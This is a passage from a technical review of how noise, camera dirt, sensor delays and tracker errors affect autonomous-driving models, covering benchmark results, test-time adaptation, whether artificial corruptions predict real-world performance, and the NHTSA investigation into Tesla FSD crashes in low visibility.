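Results for the same model also differ between studies. In this test, fog raised UniAD's collision rate from 0.13% to 0.56%. In Fang and colleagues' open-loop test, also on nuScenes, fog raised it only from 0.29% to 0.32%. The two groups simulated fog differently, and even their UniAD scores on clean data differ.

### When noise changes the model's explanation

Some driving models generate a short explanation along with the planned path. *Lost in Fog* (Priyadershi and Frtunikj, 2026) tests whether camera noise changes both the explanation and the path in NVIDIA's Alpamayo R1, which plans 64 points over 6.4 s. The researchers, who both work at NVIDIA, ran the model on 1,996 recorded driving scenes with Gaussian noise in all the camera images.

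| Noise level (σ) | Average path error | Explanation changed | Path changed by more than 5 m in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 m | – | – |
| 10 | 2.01 m | 18.1% | 18.8% |
| 30 | 2.07 m | 35.0% | 48.5% |
| 50 | 2.16 m | 45.4% | 61.0% |
| 70 | 2.30 m | 52.7% | 70.6% |

At the highest noise level, average path error rose by only 15%, although most of the paths had changed noticeably. Path error measures the distance from the human driver's recorded path, so it stays the same if noise moves a path from 2 m left of the recorded one to 2 m right of it.

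The 5 m limit in the last column isn't a distance at a single point. The researchers combine the changes at all 64 points:

total change = √(Σ_t |p_t − p′_t|²)

Here *p* is a point on the original path and *p′* is the matching point on the path planned from noisy images. If the paths drift apart steadily, a total of 5 m puts their endpoints about 1.1 m apart. The paper describes 5 m as enough for a car to cross several lanes at motorway speed, but by this definition the car would usually move much less.

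The average total change in the path was 21.8 m when the explanation changed and 4.1 m when it stayed the same. If the paths drifted apart steadily, their endpoints would be about 4.7 m and 0.9 m apart, respectively. The new explanations sounded as confident as the old ones. In one example, the original explanation was about keeping a safe distance from the car ahead, but after the researchers added noise, it was that nothing nearby needed attention.

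Priyadershi and Frtunikj counted even a single changed word as a new explanation, but 98.9% of the changed explanations involved a different action or object. They fixed the random seed that Alpamayo R1 uses to choose words, but slight noise can still change which word it chooses. Some changes may therefore come from unstable word choice rather than a failure to detect something.

A changed explanation could warn of a changed path. At the lowest noise level, it caught 79% of the path changes above 5 m and gave a false alarm in 4% of the other cases. At the highest level, it caught 63% and gave a false alarm in 27%. However, the method compares each noisy image with a clean image of the same moment, which a car on the road wouldn't have. The paper suggests comparing explanations from successive frames instead, but doesn't test this.

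### Dirt on the cameras

The NAVSIM-v2 benchmark falls between open-loop and closed-loop testing. It simulates a car following its planned path for a few seconds, then tests the planner again on synthetic images from slightly different situations. It gives the planner a single score from 0 to 100 for avoiding collisions, staying on the road, obeying traffic lights, making progress and driving comfortably.

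*PriorEye* (Yeon, Ramtoula and De Martini, 2026) tests a planner called GTRS-Dense on camera images with photographs of real dirt and frost added to them. The planner's score fell from 44.9 to 42.3 with light mud, 40.0 with fingerprints, 34.6 with frost and 21.0 with heavy mud.

The group then gave the planner stored street-level photographs of the route ahead, which dirt on the car's cameras can't affect. This raised its score to 48.6 with clean cameras and 32.8 with heavy mud. The photographs show road markings and stop signs but not the vehicles currently on the road. With clean cameras, the planner made more progress along its route but did slightly worse on collisions. Yeon and colleagues don't break down the heavy-mud score, so the effect on collisions with heavy mud is unknown.

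### Adapting a model without labels

A driving model can also adjust itself to noise during a drive. This is test-time adaptation, and it needs no human labels. The method of Fang and colleagues uses two signals, the confidence of the model's detections and the car's own later position. For each new frame, it works as follows:

1. It measures how uncertain the detections are. For a confidence *q*, the uncertainty is −q log q − (1 − q) log(1 − q), which is 0.69 at a confidence of 0.5 and 0.33 at 0.9.
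2. It runs the planner again on the previous frame and compares the position it predicts for the present with the car's measured position.
3. It slightly changes the scale and offset values in some of the network's layers to reduce both the uncertainty and the squared position error.
4. It limits how far these values can move from their recent average, and keeps the change only if the position error has fallen.

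The position signal is there because a model can become more confident while being wrong. In one experiment, the group used each signal alone to adapt UniAD to heavy pixel noise. The position signal lowered path error from 1.38 to 1.29 m but raised the collision rate from 0.95% to 0.99%. The confidence signal barely changed path error but lowered the collision rate to 0.83%. Using both lowered path error to 1.25 m and the collision rate to 0.72%.

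The group measures recovery as the share of the damage that adaptation repairs:

recovery = (error with noise − error after adaptation) / (error with noise − clean error)

Across six models with heavy pixel noise, adaptation removed an average of 36.4% of the increase in path error and 30.0% of the increase in collision rate. CoIRL-AD accounts for much of the path-error average. Noise had raised its path error by only about 0.02 m, and adaptation removed 94.8% of that increase. The average for the other five models was about 25%.

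Adaptation took 20 ms per frame on average and 47 ms for UniAD. It changed about 0.01% of the parameters. (The abstract puts this at 0.11%, but the paper's parameter counts give a tenth of that.)

### Errors in the car's own position and heading

The group also added Gaussian errors to the car's measured position and heading, and motion blur to the images. The next table shows the open-loop results for UniAD, which had a path error of 0.94 m and a collision rate of 0.29% on clean data.

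| Position and heading noise | Path error | Path error, adapted | Collision rate | Collision rate, adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 m, 0.5° | 1.62 m | 1.14 m | 0.85% | 0.23% |
| 0.5 m, 1° | 1.85 m | 1.19 m | 1.22% | 0.29% |
| 1 m, 2° | 1.68 m | 1.25 m | 1.30% | 0.32% |
| 2 m, 5° | 2.30 m | 2.25 m | 1.75% | 1.43% |
| 4 m, 10° | 4.05 m | 4.06 m | 2.68% | 1.43% |

With noise of 1 m and 2 degrees, adaptation recovered 57.5% of the lost path accuracy and removed 97.4% of the increase in collision rate. At the highest noise level, it didn't reduce path error. The noise also affects the measured position in step 2, so at that level the method is matching against positions that are several metres off.

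UniAD benefited far more than most of the other models. At error levels of 1 m and 2 degrees, path-error recovery was 2.3% for DiffusionDrive, 2.4% for DistillDrive and 8.9% for SparseDrive. The description suggests that each frame received a new random error, so these results may not apply to real positioning errors, for the same reason as the results for noisy tracks.

The open-loop results may overstate how well adaptation works. A human drove the recorded car, so its measured position reflects what a competent driver did. When the model drives, the measured position only reflects where its own plan took the car. If noise makes the model steer 0.5 m too far left and the car follows that plan, the predicted and measured positions agree, so step 2 detects no error.

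### Camera noise in closed-loop driving

Fang and colleagues also ran a closed-loop test on Bench2Drive, a set of routes in the driving simulator CARLA. The driving score runs from 0 to 100 and combines the share of the route completed with penalties for collisions and other violations. Each cell lists the results for clean images, heavy pixel noise, and noise with adaptation, in that order.

| Model | Driving score | Routes with a collision, out of 10 |
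|---|---|---|
| DriveTransformer | 55.3 → 38.7 → 43.7 | 5 → 7 → 7 |
| TCP-traj | 54.6 → 52.1 → 56.0 | 6 → 7 → 6 |
| SparseDriveV2 | 82.6 → 40.6 → 45.3 | 2 → 8 → 8 |
| TransFuser++ | 73.4 → 50.0 → 59.3 | 3 → 7 → 4 |
| SimLingo | 89.0 → 68.6 → 74.2 | 2 → 4 → 3 |

Noise lowered every model's driving score, but by very different amounts. SparseDriveV2 scored higher than TransFuser++ with clean images but lower with noisy ones, so a ranking on clean data wouldn't identify the better model for a noisy camera.

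Adaptation recovered about 27% of the average loss in driving score, but the number of runs with a collision fell only from 33 to 28. When the group tried several settings, it reported the one that scored highest after adaptation, which makes the gain look larger than it would with a setting chosen in advance. Each model drove only ten routes, so a single crash changes its collision rate by 10 percentage points. The test provides stronger evidence that severe noise causes crashes than that adaptation prevents them.

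### Delay in closed-loop driving

*SWIFT* (2026) tested delay in a larger closed-loop experiment, running 220 Bench2Drive routes three times at each setting. The simulated car kept its previous steering, throttle and brake commands until the new ones took effect. With a 100 ms delay, the driving score was 75.6 and the car completed 52% of the routes successfully. The score fell to 50.2 at 500 ms and to 11.3 at 1 s, where the car succeeded on fewer than 1% of routes.

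These delays affected the commands, not the sensor timestamps. The effect is similar to delaying all the sensors by the same amount, because the car acts on an old view of the road in both cases. The test doesn't show what happens when camera and LiDAR data come from different moments. It also changed both the age of the data and how often the model made decisions, because the model made each decision only after the previous one had taken effect. At a delay of 1 s, it made only one decision per second.

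*Multi-Resolution End-to-End Deep Neural Network for Optimizing Latency-Accuracy Tradeoff in Autonomous Driving* (2026) partly separates the effect of delay from the effect of less frequent decisions. One of its CARLA settings adds a 50 ms delay but still runs the controller every 50 ms, as in the setting without added delay. The settings with delays of 100 to 200 ms also make the controller run less often.

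Delays of more than a second also occur in real vehicles. *Triage Before Fine-Tuning* (2026) ran a driving model called DriveVA in a car on a test loop and measured a median delay of 1.50 s from input to plan. The model's computing time alone met the study's 1.2 s deadline, but preparing the input and sending out the plan pushed the total above it. The car in *SWIFT* completed almost no routes under a shorter delay than this, but the consequences may differ for DriveVA. *SWIFT* delayed individual steering and pedal commands, while DriveVA supplies a whole planned path, so the car can skip the outdated part.

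## Do artificial errors predict results on the road?

Artificial errors can show which fixes help on real data, but not by how much. In a 2019 test, a change in training recovered 21% of the accuracy that a camera detector lost to artificial corruptions, compared with 14% of the loss in real snow and 12% of the loss at night. In trajectory prediction, artificial noise prepared models well for a real tracker's errors when researchers had matched the size of the noise to those errors. Timing faults are harder to check because the nuScenes dataset leaves out badly synchronised scenes.

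### Control against realism

An artificial error lets researchers test the same scene with and without the error, so any difference in the score comes from the error. Recordings made in different weather differ in many other ways. Snowy recordings may come from different towns, with less traffic and half-buried parked cars, so a lower score in snow may not be due only to the snow's effect on the image.

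Labels are also more complete for artificial fog than for real fog. When researchers add fog to a clear image, the labels still include the cars that the fog hides. In a real foggy image, annotators can label only what they can see. A detector loses no points for missing a pedestrian the annotators couldn't see, so a test on real fog can understate how much fog harms detection.

Artificial errors may be distributed differently from real ones. For example, the independent position noise used to test trajectory predictors changes much faster than real satellite-positioning errors. Most tests also apply one fault at a time, but darkness, spray and a dirty lens can occur together on a winter evening.

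Tests usually insert faults at random, regardless of traffic. On a real car, the computer is more likely to fall behind when it has many road users to process. Suppose a late scan lowers accuracy by 10 points in dense traffic and 2 points elsewhere, and a fifth of all driving is in dense traffic. If late scans are spread evenly across all driving, each lowers accuracy by 3.6 points on average. If they all occur in dense traffic, the average is 10 points, so a test with random delays would underestimate the harm by almost two thirds.

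### Real snow and darkness

*Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection* tests whether gains on artificial corruptions carry over to real driving images. It compares two versions of Faster R-CNN, a detector that draws 2D boxes around objects in camera images. One version was trained on ordinary images. The other was also trained on a copy of each image repainted with the textures of a randomly chosen painting, which changes the surfaces of objects but keeps their shapes. Neither version was trained on the corruptions used in the test.

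The researchers tested real conditions with BDD100k, a set of 100,000 driving videos labeled by weather and time of day. They trained on clear-weather images and tested on rain and snow, and separately trained on daytime images and tested on nighttime ones. The table gives average precision (AP), averaged over overlap thresholds from 50% to 95%.

| Test images | Ordinary training | Repainted copies added | Gain |
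|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes, clean | 36.4 | 36.3 | −0.1 |
| Cityscapes, 15 artificial corruptions | 12.2 | 17.2 | 5.0 |
| Cityscapes, densest artificial fog | 18.7 | 26.2 | 7.5 |
| BDD100k, clear weather | 27.8 | 27.7 | −0.1 |
| BDD100k, rain | 27.6 | 28.0 | 0.4 |
| BDD100k, snow | 23.6 | 24.2 | 0.6 |
| BDD100k, day | 30.0 | 30.0 | 0 |
| BDD100k, night | 21.5 | 22.5 | 1.0 |

The repainted copies helped in every difficult condition, but the gains on real images were much smaller, partly because real conditions harmed detection less. Artificial corruptions lowered the ordinary detector's score by 24.2 points, compared with 4.2 for snow and 8.5 for night. The rain result is not very informative, because many images labeled as rain show only wet roads.

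The paper presents this as evidence for rain, snow and fog, but its fog is also artificial. It comes from Foggy Cityscapes, which adds computed fog to clear photographs. Training on repainted copies recovered 42% of the loss in the densest fog, about three times the share it recovered in real snow or at night. The gains in rain and snow are so small that they could come from differences between training runs.

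A third version, trained only on repainted images, shows that one model can retain more of its clean accuracy than another and still score lower. On artificial corruptions, it kept 52% of its clean accuracy, compared with 33% for the ordinary version. It also kept more in snow (89.5% against 84.9%) but slightly less at night (70.0% against 71.7%). Its actual scores in snow and at night were both about 5 points lower than the ordinary version's.

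Researchers can't make an artificial fault realistic just by matching how much it changes the pixels. When the 15 corruptions were applied to everyday photographs from the PASCAL VOC dataset, the detector tended to keep more accuracy under those that changed pixel values more, with a correlation of 0.45. Fog and brightness alter the whole image but leave object edges intact. Impulse noise harms detection badly even though it changes only a few pixels.

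The correction network of Dong, Thakkar and colleagues improved BEVFusion, a detector that combines cameras and LiDAR, about as much on real nighttime images as on artificially darkened ones. This is some evidence that results on artificial errors carry over to real ones, but it covers only one detector and one real condition. Darkness also affects mainly the cameras, so the result doesn't show whether corrections for LiDAR faults would carry over as well.

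### Random noise and real tracker errors

A predictor on a car receives tracks from a detector and a tracker, whose errors differ from random noise. *Certified Human Trajectory Prediction* (Bahari, Saadatnejad and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier work in which prediction models became drastically less accurate in a real driving pipeline. The survey *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (2025) calls for a benchmark that includes detection and tracking errors.

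Da Silva Martins and three co-authors compared artificial noise directly with a real tracker's errors. They used surveillance video of pedestrians from two datasets, Oxford Town Centre and VIRAT, training on the first 80% of each video and testing on the last 20%. In every test, the input tracks came from the BoT-SORT tracker. Most tests changed only the training, but one trained on clean tracks and passed the tracker's output through a Kalman filter before using it as input.

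To create realistic noise, the group first measured a baseline tracker's errors on the training data. They drew a noise level for each pedestrian from those measurements, then let the error drift from one reading to the next:

next error = (1 − θΔt) × current error + σ √Δt × random number

Here σ is the pedestrian's noise level, Δt is the time step, and θ sets how quickly an error fades. With the group's θ of 0.15 and a time step of 1, 85% of each error would carry over to the next reading.

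The table gives minADE in metres on Oxford Town Centre, for the best of 20 predicted paths. The row for independent noise comes from a separate experiment with almost identical baseline scores.

| Training data | VISTA | MART | SingularTrajectory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean tracks | 1.57 | 0.81 | 0.91 |
| Clean tracks, with a Kalman filter in the test | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Real output from the same tracker | 0.91 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
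| Independent Gaussian noise | 0.92 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Drifting noise | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Drifting noise, with a teacher model | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.54 |

Training on drifting artificial noise worked better than training on real tracker output for all three predictors, and the same was true on VIRAT. The researchers warn that a model trained on one tracker's output may overfit to that tracker's mistakes. The amount of data may also matter, because a recorded track contains only one set of errors, while a computer can generate new noise each time the track is used in training.

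Independent noise was less realistic than drifting noise but produced about 90% as much improvement for MART and about 70% as much for the other two models. VISTA's results need some caution because its final error is often smaller than its average error, although prediction errors normally grow with time.

The teacher model in the last row was trained on clean tracks. The group used its predictions as an extra target for a second model that received the noisy version of each track. This helped every predictor, and the teacher isn't needed after training.

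These results also support Salehi and colleagues' conclusion, drawn from artificial noise alone, that retraining works better than a Kalman filter. With BoT-SORT's tracks, training on drifting noise gave a lower minADE than filtering in five of six comparisons and tied in the sixth. However, the advantage was smaller than in the tests with artificial noise. Compared with filtering, retraining lowered SingularTrajectory's error by about 21%, but lowered DeMo++'s by roughly half.

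Tracker errors also made the predictors too confident. Each predictor gives a region that should contain the pedestrian 95% of the time. When the predictors were trained on clean tracks, the regions contained the pedestrian only 26% of the time for VISTA, 75% for SingularTrajectory and 83% for MART. A planner that relied on these regions would leave pedestrians too little room. Training with drifting noise and the teacher raised the figures to 86%, 95% and 98%. VISTA's figure rose partly because its regions became almost ten times larger.

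Tests on pedestrians filmed by a fixed camera are only a rough guide to performance in traffic seen from a moving car. The main results also omit scores for clean input tracks, so they show how much each kind of training helped but not how much the tracker's errors reduced accuracy.

### Missed objects and swapped identities

The noise in that study doesn't include missing readings or completed identity switches. In *RealTraj*, Fujii, Saito and Hachiuma (2024) simulated both on JRDB, a set of pedestrian tracks recorded by a robot. They deleted some detections, added Gaussian noise to others, and swapped the identities of people within 5 m of each other.

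The predictor takes the detections in each frame without identities, so identity swaps can't affect it, but it has to infer which detections belong to the same person. Its average error was 0.36 m on clean data, 0.42 m with missing detections and 0.43 m with position noise. Two other predictors, which rely on linked tracks, lost much more accuracy when identities were swapped.

Training against one artificial error can also help with another. Before the final training on real data, the group trained the model on simulated crowds. Training it to fill in missing detections reduced its error under position noise from 0.54 to 0.45 m, while training it to remove the noise itself reduced the error only to 0.51 m. An artificial error therefore doesn't have to match a real one exactly to be useful in training.

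It matters more that artificial errors match real ones when the aim is to estimate how often a model will fail. On the road, one event can cause several errors. When a pedestrian walks behind a van, the detector loses them, the tracker's estimate drifts, and the track may then attach to someone else who appears on the other side. If a test applied each of these errors independently to 10% of readings, all three would occur together in only 0.1% of readings.

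### Can a guarantee replace random tests?

Bahari and colleagues try to avoid choosing an error pattern at all. Their method sets a limit on how far a prediction can move for any track error up to a chosen size. It runs the predictor many times with random noise of standard deviation σ added to the track, then takes the median of each predicted coordinate. If the combined error in the track is no larger than *R*, the new median must stay between two percentiles of the original predictions:

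lower percentile = Φ(−R/σ), upper percentile = Φ(R/σ)

Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. If *R* equals σ, the limits are the 16th and 84th percentiles. The combined error is the square root of the sum of the squared errors at every position. The group's tracks have nine positions, so an error of 0.1 m at each gives a combined error of 0.3 m, whether the errors drift together or point in random directions.

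The guarantee is less useful for large tracking errors. If all nine positions are wrong by 0.5 m, the combined error is 1.5 m. With σ at 0.5 m, the limits would be roughly the 0.1th and 99.9th percentiles, which could be too far apart to help a planner. The guarantee can't apply to a missed pedestrian, who has no track. The limits also concern how far a prediction moves, so a prediction that was wrong from the start can satisfy them. When the model predicts several paths, the method certifies the one closest to the true path, but a car can't know in advance which one that is.

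### Timing faults that datasets leave out

nuScenes excludes scenes with poor synchronisation, so Wang and colleagues had to choose their own delays. In training, they spread these evenly up to 0.5 s, which they describe as a worst case that could be uncommon but have a high impact.

Real delays are unlikely to be spread so evenly. Wang and colleagues list three causes: sensors that run at different rates or can't be triggered together, competition for computing power, and sensor failures. Different sampling rates produce small offsets all the time. An overloaded computer would tend to produce delays in bursts, and a failed sensor could leave the system with old data for much longer. A detector's average score over evenly spread delays doesn't show how well it would perform in any of these situations.

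Measurements from test cars would show which delays matter most, but short recordings can miss rare faults. Zoox used a 30-minute log to establish the range of delays in one car, but this doesn't show how often each delay occurs across a fleet. If a fault occurred at random once every 10 minutes on average, a 30-minute log would have a 5% chance of missing it. A fleet would need about 3,000 hours of driving for a 95% chance of recording a fault that occurs once every 1,000 hours.

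Operators could publish capture and arrival times without releasing any images. They would also need an independent check of the timestamps, like the filmed time signal in *FoMo*.

Without such measurements, it's hard to decide whether to use a repair. Training on delayed data, for example, lowers accuracy on synchronised data, so it helps overall only if late scans are common enough to outweigh that loss.

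Results with artificial delays can also change when the driving scenes are real. For example, CoBEVFlow's lead over V2X-ViT shrank on real recordings. The delays in that test were still artificial, so it doesn't show how well CoBEVFlow would handle a real radio link.

### Tesla crashes in poor visibility

Crash investigations provide evidence from real roads, but with much less detail about the sensors. In October 2024, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation into Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), a camera-only driver-assistance system that needs a driver to supervise it, after four crashes in reduced visibility. According to *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare*, one of the four cars, a 2021 Model Y, struck and killed a pedestrian.

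The next stage, an engineering analysis, began on 18 March 2026, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). It covers about 3.2 million vehicles. This stage often precedes a recall, but it isn't a finding that the cars are defective. On 2 July, NHTSA asked Tesla for more data in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* described the investigation as still active in October 2026.

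The investigation focuses on FSD's degradation detection, software meant to detect poor camera visibility and warn the driver. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* quotes the regulator's findings so far. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the system didn't detect conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no warning until immediately before impact. In further crashes identified through Tesla's responses, FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Tesla later updated the software, but the update would have affected only three of the nine crashes under review.

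These crashes suggest that robustness tests should also check whether a system detects its own loss of accuracy, which mAP and retention don't measure. The system also has to warn the driver early. At 30 m/s, a driver who takes 2 s to react travels 60 m before braking and another 75 m while braking at 6 m/s². If fog limits visibility to 50 m, as at MultiCorrupt's highest level, a warning triggered by detecting the obstacle comes far too late, so the system has to respond to the fog itself.

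The crash reports can't show how much poor visibility raises the risk. That would require a comparison of crash rates:

relative risk = (crashes in poor visibility / distance driven in poor visibility) / (crashes in clear conditions / distance driven in clear conditions)

The nine crashes provide only the first of these four numbers, and NHTSA believes that limits in Tesla's data and labelling could have led to under-reporting. The drivers' reactions also affected the outcomes, so even a complete crash rate would reflect both the car and the driver.

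Jalopnik argues that radar or LiDAR would have helped because low visibility has little effect on them. This argument is more convincing for radar than for LiDAR, since fog and dust also scatter laser pulses. The crashes all involve a camera-only system, so they can't show whether either sensor would have helped, and they provide no evidence about mismatched camera and LiDAR data.
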